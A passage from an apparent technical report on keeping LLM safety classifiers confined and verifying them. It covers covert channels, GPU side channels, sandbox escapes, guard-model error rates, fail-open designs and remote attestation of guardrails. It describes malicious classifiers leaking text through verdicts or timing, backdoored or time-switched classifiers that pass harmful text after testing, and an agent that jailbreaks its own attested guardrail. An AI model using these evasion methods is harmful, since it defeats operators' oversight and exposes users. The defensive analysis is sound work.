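A classifier without memory or access to random numbers should give the same verdict every time it reads the same text, so repeating the text reveals nothing new through the verdict. A classifier with random numbers can leak a different part of the text each time. Hunt and colleagues warn that a malicious module could eventually leak a whole input this way if the user kept submitting it. They therefore let the user deny a module random numbers, and Ryoan renews all its secure connections whenever one breaks, which prevents the machine's owner from replaying an input. The operator of an LLM classifier can turn off random sampling so that the model always outputs its most probable token, which does little harm because verdicts do not need variety.

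Repeated text is harder to avoid in a chat service. Operators often send the classifier the whole conversation so far with each new message, so it receives the opening message again at every turn. Each input is longer than the last, and a malicious classifier could use the length to decide which bit of the opening message to leak next, without random numbers or memory. If the operator checks both prompts and responses, a conversation of 20 exchanges gives the classifier 40 chances to leak a bit. Sending only the newest message would prevent this, but the classifier would lose the context it needs to judge a reply such as "yes, do that".

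The operator can also stop sending logs to the supplier. The supplier then finds it harder to diagnose faults or improve the classifier, and the operator has to do more of the monitoring itself. If the operator is mainly concerned about the supplier, this is probably the most valuable measure, because it stops the supplier from observing leaks instead of just limiting how much information the classifier can leak. Other observers may remain, especially if the operator shares hardware with strangers.

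### Caches and speculative execution

Two programs that take turns on the same processor core can communicate through its cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. The receiver fills the cache with its own data. The sender then runs and replaces some of that data. Finally, the receiver measures how long it takes to reread its data, and a longer time means the sender replaced more of it.

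Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues measured this channel and four similar ones in *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020). The channels carried between 0.4 and about 4 bits each time the sender had a turn. With one-millisecond turns, the data cache alone carried 833 bits a second, enough to leak a 1,024-bit encryption key in just over a second. The researchers used a simple encoding and thought a better one could be much faster.

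Software could not close the channels. When the operating system tried to clear the data cache by filling it with other data, the channel's capacity fell by only 70%. The researchers then added an instruction that resets the relevant parts of the processor. Their first version still leaked because it did not reset the circuits that choose which cache entry to replace. After they included those circuits, the measurements for all five channels were consistent with no leakage. The test covered only programs that take turns on one core, not leaks between neighbouring cores.

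Processors can also weaken a sandbox's control over which memory a program reads. To save time, a processor predicts the result of a check and continues before the check finishes. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results but leaves traces in the cache. Spectre attacks use those traces to read memory that the check should have protected. This is a particular concern for sandboxes that rely on software checks, as WebAssembly often does.

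*Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) gives a precise way to state what a processor may reveal. A contract lists observations about a program's execution, such as the addresses the program reads. A processor satisfies the contract if any two runs that match on all those observations look identical to an attacker who watches the hardware. This resembles non-interference, except that the attacker can also see the processor's internal state.

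Guarnieri and colleagues found that, with several proposed processor defences, ordinary bounds checks are enough for a sandbox to keep a malicious program from reading other memory. A benign program that handles secrets still needs extra precautions on the same processors. Neither the bounds checks nor the precautions protect the text an operator gives to a malicious classifier, because the classifier can leak that text without reading anything out of bounds.

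Enclaves have similar gaps. On the Intel processors that Ryoan used, the operating system could see which blocks of memory an enclave was reading, and researchers had already used such traces to reconstruct images and words in documents. This matters to customers of a hosted classifier but not to an operator that owns the machine. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, notes that nobody has systematically studied how these attacks apply to the memory accesses of LLMs inside enclaves.

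### Leaks between GPUs

Giving each customer a separate GPU does not fully isolate them, because GPUs in one server may still share the host's memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a channel between two GPUs that had no direct connection. The sender writes to many different pages of the host's memory to signal a one and pauses to signal a zero. The receiver measures how long it takes to read its own memory, which slows down when the sender is active. The channel transmitted 20 bits a second with almost no errors, nearly twice the rate at which a classifier handling a million requests a day would output one-bit verdicts.

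The same delays revealed information about LLMs whose operators were not cooperating. In some tests, a program on a neighbouring GPU inferred with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.955 whether a model had refused a request, where guessing would give 0.5. The method works only if refusals are shorter than other answers and the model continually writes data to the host's memory. It failed on about a third of newly started victim processes, and the leak from one production system with short bursts of traffic was too weak to use. Song and colleagues reduced the attacker's accuracy to chance by putting the two customers on separate memory controllers or making the victim's pattern of memory use uniform.

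NVIDIA also lets operators divide a GPU into partitions, using a feature called Multi-Instance GPU (MIG). In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) tested these partitions on the GH200, a module that combines a processor and a GPU. The GH200 counts how often GPU programs read each region of the processor's memory, and moves busy regions to the GPU. All partitions share a limited pool of counters, so a program in one partition can use them up and stop another partition's data from moving. The researchers used this effect to send about 8,500 bits a second between partitions, with a 1.5% error rate. From delays in the driver, they also estimated how many tokens another customer's LLM had processed, with an average error of 4.6.

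NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider this a security issue, because the leakage was coarse and untrusted customers do not share NVLink, its connection between GPUs. They reply that the attack does not require a shared NVLink connection. Coarse leakage hinders spying on an honest neighbour more than it hinders a malicious classifier, which can shape its own activity to send a clear signal.

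Data can also leak through NVLink. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2025) used it to send more than 70,000 bits a second between two GPUs, with an error rate just under 5%. They also detected leakage between virtual machines on Google's cloud.

| Channel | Measured by | Bits per second | Total if it runs all day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host memory shared by two GPUs | Song and colleagues | 20 | 216 kB |
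| Data cache of one processor core | Wistoff and colleagues | 833 | 9 MB |
| Counters shared by GPU partitions | Nazaraliyev and colleagues | 8,500 | 92 MB |
| NVLink between GPUs | Zhang and colleagues | 70,000 | 756 MB |

These rates come from experiments in which the sender and receiver cooperated, and they leave out the overhead of correcting errors. A supplier would also have to get its own program onto the hardware that runs the operator's classifier. The operator can prevent this by running no other outside code on that machine, but that leaves spare capacity idle.

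How much a classifier can leak also depends on whether the supplier provides code or only weights. A supplier that provides code can try to control caches and memory traffic directly. If it provides only weights for a standard model, the operator's inference software determines most of the memory accesses. The weights mainly affect which tokens the model writes and how many, so limiting the output to one or two tokens leaves little to exploit.

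### Data left in GPU memory

A GPU can also leak text without the classifier doing anything to cause it. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) showed that many GPUs did not clear a type of working memory between programs, so one user of a shared GPU could read data from another user's LLM session. Confining a classifier on such a GPU would not prevent this, because the text it processed would remain in memory after it finished.

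Errors in GPU memory can do even more damage. ThaiCERT's *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (April 2026) reported that researchers had deliberately caused such errors, used them to read and write other data in the GPU's memory, and then taken control of the host.

### Flaws in the sandbox itself

The calculation in bits applies only while the sandbox works. A program that escapes can send whole messages over the host's network connection. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs, has been one weak point for LLM classifiers in containers.

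| Disclosed | Affected versions | Possible effect | Severity out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Up to 1.16.1 | Escape from the container and complete control of the host | 9.0 |
| July 2025 | Up to 1.17.7 | Escape from the container and full root access to the host | 9.0 |
| July 2026 | Up to 1.19.0 | Running code, gaining privileges and altering data | 8.5 |

CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2024-104* (2024) gives the details of the 2024 flaw. For the 2025 flaw, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) gives the severity, and TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* (2025) describes the escape. The newest entry, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), mentions higher privileges but does not say that a program could leave its container. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*, version 1.19.1 contains the fix. Installing updates promptly limits exposure after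 each disclosure but could not have protected anyone beforehand.

The GPU driver on the host is another weak point, and gVisor still passes requests to it. In May 2026, NVIDIA fixed 14 flaws in its drivers and virtual-GPU software. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports that the most serious could let an attacker run code, steal data or gain higher privileges.

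Containers also depend on the host's kernel. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* cites a security company's count of 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026. That figure overstates the danger to any one sandbox, because many flaws affect features a given container cannot reach. The main flaw in the article, for example, requires permission to administer the network, which a classifier does not need. The researchers quoted in the article still conclude that containers are no longer a safe boundary, and the article reports advice to run untrusted programs in micro-virtual machines.

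Virtual machines can also fail to contain a program. Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* reports a flaw in how the kernel handled network traffic from virtual machines. The flaw went unnoticed from 2008 until a researcher found it through a contest held in August 2026. In a test on the cloud company Vercel's sandboxes, the researcher read parts of the host's memory from inside a virtual machine. This account comes from a single trade report. A classifier whose virtual machine had no network interface would not be able to reach the flaw. An operator can limit the damage from other escapes by blocking outgoing connections on a separate firewall, since a program that takes over the host can switch off the host's own firewall rules.

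## What does a sandbox do, and not do, for the correctness of verdicts?

A classifier in an inescapable sandbox could still return the wrong verdict every time. The sandbox limits where the text can go, but it does not ensure that verdicts are correct, meaning that they match the operator's policy. It does affect correctness indirectly, because it makes the classifier easier to keep at a tested version and harder to keep up to date.

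### Why neither property implies the other

A classifier can be confined or unconfined, and accurate or inaccurate, in any combination. If someone changes any confined classifier's program to answer "safe" to everything, it remains confined because it still stores and sends nothing, but it now misses every harmful text. If someone adds a line of code to an accurate classifier that posts each message to the supplier's server, its verdicts stay the same, but it is no longer confined.

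| | Accurate | Useless |
|---|---|---|
| **Confined** | A good guard model on a machine with no outgoing connections | A program that always answers "safe" |
| **Leaky** | A good hosted classifier whose supplier keeps every message | A malicious package that steals the text and returns random verdicts |

This argument assumes that the supplier cannot see the verdicts. If it can, the two properties conflict, because an accurate verdict reveals whether the text was harmful. Non-interference requires that nothing the supplier observes depends on the text, so only a classifier that gave every text the same verdict would then satisfy it.

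Even Ryoan confines a module without checking that it works correctly, as Hunt and colleagues acknowledge. An operator estimating a classifier's miss rate should therefore give no weight to the supplier's evidence of isolation.

### Which wrong verdicts get noticed

Lampson remarked that bad service leaves evidence in its outputs. This holds up well for false blocks, which developers discuss in public. An April 2026 thread on the OpenAI Developer Community forum, for example, discusses a maths question that the moderation system flagged for self-harm and violence because it contained the word "elimination".

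Software can detect a block even if the user doesn't report it. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, Azure OpenAI returns an error code when its filter rejects a prompt. When every response passes, the reply contains no moderation details in the case Microsoft documents, so a miss looks the same as a correct pass.

A filter that does nothing can go unnoticed for the same reason. In December 2025, a user of Microsoft's AI platform reported that he had set a content filter to block harmful text and tried to trigger every category, but the filter never responded (Klymok, 2025, *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working*). This is one person's account, and the fault may have been in the configuration. But he discovered the problem only because he tested the filter, and ordinary traffic might not have revealed it for months.

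Misses can also be very common. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three downloadable guard models on 13 public datasets. Averaged over the datasets, the models' false-block rates were 0.06 to 0.10 and their miss rates were 0.46 to 0.59. Many of the datasets contain jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in a text to take control of the LLM that reads it), so the miss rates would probably be lower for plainly worded harmful requests.

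Suppose Qwen3Guard, one of the three, had the same error rates in a service with 100,000 messages a day, of which 1% were harmful. It would miss 460 of the 1,000 harmful messages and block 6,930 harmless ones. If one wrongly blocked user in 50 complained, the operator would receive about 140 complaints a day about false blocks and perhaps none about misses. An operator who relied on complaints would keep raising the blocking threshold, and the classifier would miss more harmful messages.

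In this example, about one in 200 passed messages is a miss, so a reviewer would have to read about 200 passed messages to find each one. The sandbox does not prevent this review, because the operator has both the text and the verdict outside it. Privacy rules might prevent it, for example if the operator has promised customers that no employee will read their messages.

Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft tested how well a second model, given the text and the guard's verdict, could predict whether the verdict was right. None of the examples used to train or prompt the second model came from the dataset it was tested on. The most successful method used GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples. Its simplest version identified 72% of the wrong verdicts from Granite Guardian, the weakest guard, and about three quarters of the verdicts it flagged were wrong. For Qwen3Guard, it identified 57%, and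 only slightly more than half of the verdicts it flagged were wrong.

The researchers also tried smaller models that return a probability of correctness. Those probabilities were too unreliable to estimate a guard's overall error rate, with an average gap of at least 20 percentage points between predicted and actual correctness. The probabilities were more useful for ranking verdicts, so that a stronger model could re-examine the doubtful ones.

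Some privacy rules forbid even another model to read the text. For that case, Faulkner and colleagues replaced each text with a noisy string of bits derived from its meaning. For two of the three guards, this method could select fewer than 2% of the verdicts if at most 10% of those selected were allowed to be wrong. Strict protection of the text can therefore leave the operator knowing little about how often its classifier is wrong.

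### Keeping the tested version in use

A test measures the classifier's errors under one configuration, which includes the weights, the code, the policy and everything else that affects the run except the text being classified. If the configuration changes afterwards, the old results may no longer apply.

Test results for one version of a classifier can be badly wrong for the next, even when the product keeps its name. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a collection of test data based on written safety policies, includes a legal test set named after the California Bar. The first version of Llama Guard flagged none of the harmless texts in that set, Llama Guard 2 flagged 90% of them, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 60%. The first version was not necessarily the best, since it may also have missed many harmful texts. But a law firm that tested one version and then received the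 next would have had a very different service.

Operators of hosted classifiers have limited control over such changes. Model Armor, Google Cloud's service for screening prompts and responses, has numbered versions, but its *Model Armor filter version history* lists several changes within version 3 in June and July 2026, some of them meant to improve accuracy. According to Google Cloud's *Set the filter version*, an operator can stay on a superseded version for 90 days, during which every response carries a notice. After that, the service uses the current stable version even if the operator's settings still name the old one.

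According to a copy of its moderation guide, OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and policies built on the model's scores may need recalibration. A threshold of 0.7 that gave an acceptable balance of errors last year may give a different balance now.

A sandbox on the operator's own machine can prevent a classifier from changing after it has been tested. The classifier cannot fetch new weights or rules without a network connection, and it cannot alter the ones it has if the disk is read-only. If the sandbox also resets the classifier after every request, earlier messages cannot affect its next verdict. Without that reset, a classifier could count its calls, judge the first 10,000 correctly and then start passing harmful text, which a test of 5,000 messages would not reveal.

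These benefits come from the way sandboxes usually work, not from non-interference itself. Non-interference restricts what flows out and permits anything to flow in. A supplier could send a confined classifier new rules every hour over a one-way connection, and no user's text would leak. Ryoan permits something similar. Its prototype identifies a module by the supplier's signing key, so it would accept any version that the supplier had signed, and a module can download data while it initialises. An operator who wants the tested version to remain in use has to fix it separately:

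- Record a cryptographic hash of the weights, the code and the container image, and check it at every start.
- Store the policy text, the threshold and the decoding settings together with that hash.
- Disable downloads during initialisation as well as afterwards.
- Give the classifier a fixed clock, or none, so that it cannot change its behaviour on a chosen date.

Even then, the traffic can change while p stays the same. Users invent new slang and attackers invent new jailbreaks, so the miss rate can rise with no change to the classifier. A fixed version also doesn't help against a backdoor, which would have been in the weights during the test but inactive without its trigger.

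### The cost of fixing a version

A confined classifier cannot send error reports to its supplier or receive corrections. This matters most for jailbreaks, where suppliers keep responding to new attacks. Google Cloud changed Model Armor's filters at least four times between mid-June and mid-September 2026. It lists higher recall for jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection in version 4, dated 12 November, but gives no figures. An operator who updated a comparable classifier once a year would go months without such improvements.

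The loss of error reports from sandboxing may be smaller than it seems. Microsoft says that it does not use prompts or responses to improve its filters without the user's consent, so a supplier that hosts a classifier does not necessarily learn from its errors. An operator who sandboxes the classifier can also send the supplier artificial examples written to reproduce an error, though writing them takes work and they may omit the detail that caused it.

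An operator can still update a sandboxed classifier, but has to install each new version deliberately. The operator downloads the new version, runs both versions on the same test set and compares their error rates. It can then run both on live traffic for a few days, acting only on the old version's verdicts, and have someone read the messages on which they disagree. This takes much less work than reading a random sample, because the versions will agree on most messages, but it cannot reveal harmful messages that both miss. Testing also delays the update, which leaves the service exposed in the meantime to whatever attack the update addresses.

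### When no verdict arrives

A sandbox can itself prevent a verdict by stopping a classifier that exceeds its memory limit or misses the deadline that keeps running time from leaking information. The operator's software then has to either let the text through (fail open) or block it (fail closed).

Often nobody has deliberately chosen whether the system fails open or closed. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that an error handler that logs the problem and continues fails open, while one that turns every error into a refusal fails closed. The blog also claims that almost no team can say which its own system does, but its evidence for this is unclear.

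Large hosted services tend to fail open. If Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered, and the only sign is an error object in the response, which the operator's application has to check for. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that the platform skips screening when Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal error, and warns that this can expose unscreened text. Gateways often do the same. TrueFoundry's gateway keeps processing requests by default when a guardrail fails. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* describes a plug-in that has a 30-second timeout and fails open unless the operator changes the setting.

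Other products block by default. LangWatch's gateway replaces the response with an error message if the classifier that checks it is unavailable. Penserai, another gateway, denies the action if its LLM evaluator times out, hits a rate limit or returns something the gateway cannot parse. By default, the plug-in from the monitoring company Fiddler blocks text when its server is unreachable but lets text through when a check inside the server fails, so an operator who tested it by disconnecting the network would wrongly conclude that it blocks on every failure.

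Random failures have little effect on the error rates. Suppose that a classifier has a miss rate of 0.15 and fails to answer on 1% of requests, whatever they contain. If the system fails open, the miss rate becomes

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.01 = 0.1585.

If the system fails closed, a false-block rate of 0.09 rises to 0.0991. Failures that a user can cause can have a larger effect. If very long messages make the classifier exceed its time limit and the system fails open, an attacker can pad every harmful request and get all of them through.

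A malicious classifier could crash on selected messages instead of giving false verdicts if the system fails open, or shut down the whole service if it fails closed. Hunt and colleagues left denial of service out of Ryoan's scope because an untrusted program can always refuse to run.

Failing closed seems the better default for a public chatbot that might give out dangerous instructions, if the operator can tolerate the interruptions. An internal tool that summarises meeting notes could reasonably fail open. The operator can also keep a small, fast classifier in reserve and use its verdict when the main one fails.

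The log should distinguish a missing verdict from a "safe" one. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* warns that a normal response without a block signal does not prove that screening took place, and recommends tracking skipped checks separately.

### What a "safe" verdict can release

The damage from a wrong verdict depends on what the operator's software does with it. If "safe" alone is enough to run a tool call, one missed detection can let the call delete a database. If the call must also be on a list of permitted actions and within the user's own access rights, the same miss may cause no harm. In the safer design, the classifier can block a call, but a "safe" verdict never authorizes one.

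Even a correct "unsafe" verdict sometimes has no effect. When an operator turns on Model Armor for a whole project with Google Cloud's standard command, the service by default records violations but lets the text through until the operator switches to blocking mode. This default is useful during a trial period, but dangerous if everyone assumes that the filter is blocking unsafe text.

A correct verdict can also come too late when responses are streamed. Many services show a response while the main model is still writing it, so the user may read the first sentences before the classifier reaches its verdict. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor*, the documentation for a gateway plug-in, says that unsafe content may appear briefly before the stream stops. Holding back the whole response until the verdict arrives would prevent this, but the user would wait longer.

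The operator can limit the harm from false blocks by choosing a mild response. OpenAI's suggested uses for its moderation results include filtering the content, sending it for review and taking action against the account. A student whose question about elimination in algebra is blocked can rephrase it, but an account suspension is much harder to reverse.

### Combining two classifiers

An operator can also require a text to pass two classifiers. Suppose the first has a miss rate of 0.15 and a false-block rate of 0.09, and the second has rates of 0.20 and 0.10. (Comparisons such as the one by Artificial Analysis report recall and specificity, which are one minus these rates.) The combined error rates depend on the rule for combining the verdicts and on how often the classifiers make the same mistakes.

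| Rule | Miss rate if errors are independent | Miss rate if errors overlap fully | False-block rate if errors are independent | False-block rate if errors overlap fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block if either flags | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Block only if both flag | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.009 | 0.09 |

Under the first rule, a harmful text gets through only if both classifiers miss it. If their errors are independent, that happens with probability 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03. If their errors overlap fully, the second classifier misses everything the first one misses, and the miss rate stays at 0.15. A harmless text gets through only if neither classifier flags it, so the false-block rate is 1 − 0.91 × 0.90, or about 0.18, if the errors are independent.

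Whether adding the second classifier is worthwhile depends on how rare harmful messages are. If 1% of a million messages are harmful, it would prevent 1,200 misses, assuming the two classifiers' errors are independent. It would also cause about 90,000 more false blocks, or 75 for each miss prevented. A service that sends flagged messages to a slower, more accurate check might accept that, but one that refuses them outright probably would not.

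MLCommons combined several evaluator models to build an automatic judge for *AILuminate* (2025), its benchmark of how safely LLMs respond. It prioritized a low rate of missed violations and repeatable results. It keeps the exact rule secret so that nobody can use it to get a perfect score.

Real pairs of classifiers usually fall somewhere between independence and full overlap. If ρ is the correlation between their misses on harmful texts, the probability that both miss is

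0.15 × 0.20 + ρ × √(0.15 × 0.85 × 0.20 × 0.80) ≈ 0.03 + 0.143ρ.

If the two classifiers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, about 10% of harmful texts get past both, so the second classifier catches only a third of what the first one misses. The operator can estimate the overlap by running both on the same labelled texts. If their misses were independent, about 30 out of 1,000 harmful texts would get past both. If 100 do, the operator should look for a different second classifier.

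Classifiers from two companies may still make the same errors. Cloudflare's AI gateway guardrails run on Llama Guard 3 8B, so an operator who already runs that model and adds Cloudflare's service would largely pay for the same verdict twice. Different models may also have learned from similar data. Separate sandboxes prevent one classifier from tampering with the other, but they do not remove errors that both learned in training.

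Using two classifiers need not double the delay, because they can run in parallel. Traefik, which sells a gateway that can run guards from several suppliers this way, notes that the delay then equals that of the slowest guard. However, a second classifier adds another source of failures. If each classifier fails to answer on 1% of requests, independently of the other, a system that fails closed will block about 2% of its traffic for that reason alone.

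## What does proof that the classifier ran establish?

An operator that runs a classifier on its own machine can check the hash of the classifier's files at every start, but nobody outside the operator's organization can repeat that check. A chatbot's users have only the operator's word that a classifier screened the reply, and an operator that uses a hosted classifier has only the supplier's word about which model produced each verdict. Proof of execution is evidence that a particular program processed a particular text, but it doesn't show that the program's verdict was correct.

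### How remote attestation works

Enclaves can supply such evidence through remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about the code inside an enclave for someone who cannot inspect the machine. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use it to prove to users that a classifier ran:

1. The operator loads a program f into an enclave, and the platform computes a hash of it, m. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters a single byte of the original.
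2. The program takes the user's message x, runs the classifier and the main model, and produces a response r.
3. The program computes a second hash, d = Hash(x, r).
4. The platform signs m and d together, using a private key that the operator cannot read.
5. The user checks the signature against the platform's published key, compares m with a hash computed from the public source code, and compares d with a hash of the message and response.

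If all three checks succeed, the user knows that a genuine enclave ran exactly the program f and that r was its response to x. The second conclusion depends on f being public, so that anyone can read the code and see that it hashes the real message and response. Unless the user or someone they rely on has read the code, the user learns only that some fixed program ran.

An operator might also try to reuse an old attestation. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) guards against this with a challenge. The requester sends this value with the request, and the hardware includes it in the signed statement. An old attestation would contain the wrong challenge.

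### The Proof-of-Guardrail experiment

Jin and colleagues consider an operator who advertises a public classifier and then skips it, misconfigures it or runs an altered version. The user wants to detect this, while the operator wants to keep the rest of the agent secret, including its system prompt.

The solution is a public wrapper program that contains the classifier's code and settings. The enclave loads and measures the wrapper before it receives the private agent, so the measurement does not cover the agent. In the test version, the agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that uses tools and answers messages on chat platforms. The agent could reach an LLM only through a proxy in the wrapper, which applied the classifier to inputs, tool calls and outputs. The system ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's enclave service, so a user who checks an attestation has to trust Amazon.

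The researchers then simulated three kinds of tampering:

| What the attacker changed | Check that failed | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| A line of the classifier's code | Measurement m | 10 of 10 |
| A random byte of the attestation | Signature | 100 of 100 |
| The response shown to the user | Hash d | 100 of 100 |

Hash and signature checks are designed to fail on any change, so a missed change would have pointed to a bug. The trials confirm that the software compares the right values, but none of them tested whether harmful text could get past a classifier whose code was intact.

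Running inside the enclave added between 25% and 38% to response times. A check with Llama Guard 3 took 547 milliseconds instead of 421, and generating a response took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. These percentages are rough because times varied a lot between requests. Producing the attestation took about another 98 milliseconds, and the user could verify it in 5 milliseconds. In total, the enclave and one attestation added about a second to a check and a response, which most chatbot users would probably tolerate.

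The enclave needed a machine that cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much, mainly because a Nitro enclave has to hold its whole software system in memory. That is still only about $140 a month, but neither machine ran the classifier's weights or the main model, and running either would have cost far more.

### Valid proofs of wrong verdicts

Jin and colleagues also tested the classifier, Llama Guard 3, on ToxicChat, a dataset of conversations between users and a chatbot. It missed 46% of the unsafe texts (recall 0.54), and 41% of the texts it flagged were harmless (precision 0.59). Every missed text could have come with an attestation that passed all three checks. The researchers warn against interpreting or advertising proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

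A dishonest operator can search for the classifier's mistakes instead of waiting for them to occur by chance. Users can verify the classifier only if its code is public, so the operator can run a private copy and rephrase a harmful text until it passes. The operator can then build that phrasing into the agent, whose code is secret. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that jailbreaks its own guardrail and misleads users with false advice while presenting a valid proof.

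The agent might also attack the wrapper. Both run in the same enclave, so an agent that could execute arbitrary commands there might disable the classifier after the hardware had measured it. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting prompts but not code from the operator. Sandboxing the agent inside the enclave would be another way to protect the wrapper.

The prototype's design weakens even the claim that the declared classifier ran. The wrapper called Llama Guard 3 over the internet through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to hosted models, instead of running the classifier itself. The attestation therefore covered the wrapper and the call, but not the weights that produced the verdict. The wrapper can verify that it reached OpenRouter, but not which model answered. Jin and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether to trust such outside services.

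In the version where the agent itself requests the attestation, the signature covers only the response, not the user's message. An operator could therefore take a genuine attestation for "Yes, that is safe" and present it under a different question.

### What each kind of proof covers

Other methods prove different statements and require trust in different parties.

| Evidence | Statement | Who or what must be trusted |
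|---|---|---|
| Attested wrapper that calls a hosted classifier | This wrapper handled the text and called this service | The enclave platform and the classifier's host |
| Attested run of the classifier | These weights gave this output for this input | The makers of the processor and GPU |
| Attested benchmark | These weights got this score on this test set | The enclave platform and whoever wrote and labelled the test |
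| Zero-knowledge proof | The weights the supplier committed to gave this output for this input | The cryptography and the proof software |
| Statistical test | The service's outputs look like those of the reference model | Whoever supplied the reference model |

The statistical test also works only if the host cannot recognise the test questions. An attested benchmark is the only entry that measures correctness, and it covers only one test set.

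### Attesting weights and test scores

Chantasantitam and colleagues run the model inside the protected hardware, an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100, which avoids the gap left by an outside API. The signed statement contains hashes of the input, the model, the tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model reads) and the output, along with the GPU's own attestation. They report less than 11% overhead for common operations. The user still needs a trustworthy source for the expected hash, because they cannot tell from a hash whose model it belongs to.

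The hardware protection should delay a classifier only slightly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on an H100 with and without it. The protection increased the time to the first token from 65 to 71 milliseconds for a single request, and from 68 to 79 with 64 requests at once. The first token matters most for a classifier like Llama Guard because it normally contains the verdict.

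The same method can prove a test result. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) proposes attesting a model's measured accuracy, fairness and robustness as well as its individual outputs. It relies on outside certifiers for facts an enclave cannot measure, such as a dataset's origin. The system keeps the whole computation inside an Intel SGX enclave, which Chantasantitam and colleagues say is impractical for LLMs.

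Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a version for an auditor and a model owner who do not trust each other. The auditor sends encrypted test code and data into an enclave, and the owner sends encrypted weights. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox so that malicious code in the test or the model cannot alter the measurements. It releases a single overall score, signs it with hashes of the model, code and data, and publishes the result in a public log. When a user sends a prompt, the enclave that serves the model checks that its weights match the log and signs the response along with the audited score.

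An attested audit might show that a classifier, identified by a hash of its weights, missed 46% of the harmful texts in a dataset identified by its own hash. Operators would find that more useful than proof that the classifier ran. Because the test data stay secret, the supplier also cannot train the classifier on them. But a test made of easy examples would produce a flattering score with a valid signature, so the score's usefulness depends on the quality of the test.

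The prototype was slow because Nitro enclaves have no GPU access. It generated 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU server. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU server's $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves with GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

They also had to compress the model to fit, which lowered its score on a general-knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. Their protocol lets an owner audit a compressed copy and deploy the full model, treating the audit as an approximation. Doing this with a classifier would be unsafe, because small changes in its scores can move texts across the blocking threshold.

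An operator may also want a record of many verdicts. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a monitor inside an enclave that compares each of an agent's tool calls with a policy, allows or blocks it, and adds the action and the verdict to a chain of hashes. A regulator can then check the record without trusting the company that kept it. The attestations added less than 1% overhead. But a language model judges whether a call complies with privacy law, so an intact record can still contain wrong judgements.

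### Physical attacks on enclaves

Attestation assumes that nobody has tampered with the server's hardware. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude attackers who attach devices to the memory connections or swap the GPU, and KNOX excludes all attacks that need physical access.

Researchers have found flaws in enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues list side channels, active attacks and, in 2025, memory aliasing, in which two addresses refer to the same memory. Because an attestation identifies the enclave's firmware and software, users can reject versions with a known flaw. Rejecting those versions would not help against someone with physical access who obtained the signing key and used it to sign a false statement that the classifier had run.

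The risk therefore depends on who controls physical access to the servers. A supplier that hosts a classifier on its own servers has that access, and it is also the party whose claims the attestation is meant to check. A supplier that rents servers from a large cloud company would need help from someone inside the data centre to get access.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted hardware. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each text, the supplier runs the classifier and computes a proof that the committed weights produce the resulting verdict. The operator can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the computation.

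Computing the proof takes much longer than running the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and finds proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. For the two systems where the time without a proof was also reported, adding the proof made the run roughly 10 to 1,000 times slower. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the proof system zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. Proving can also be slow for small models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports about 104 seconds on 32 processor threads for the smallest version of GPT-2 and a 16-token text.

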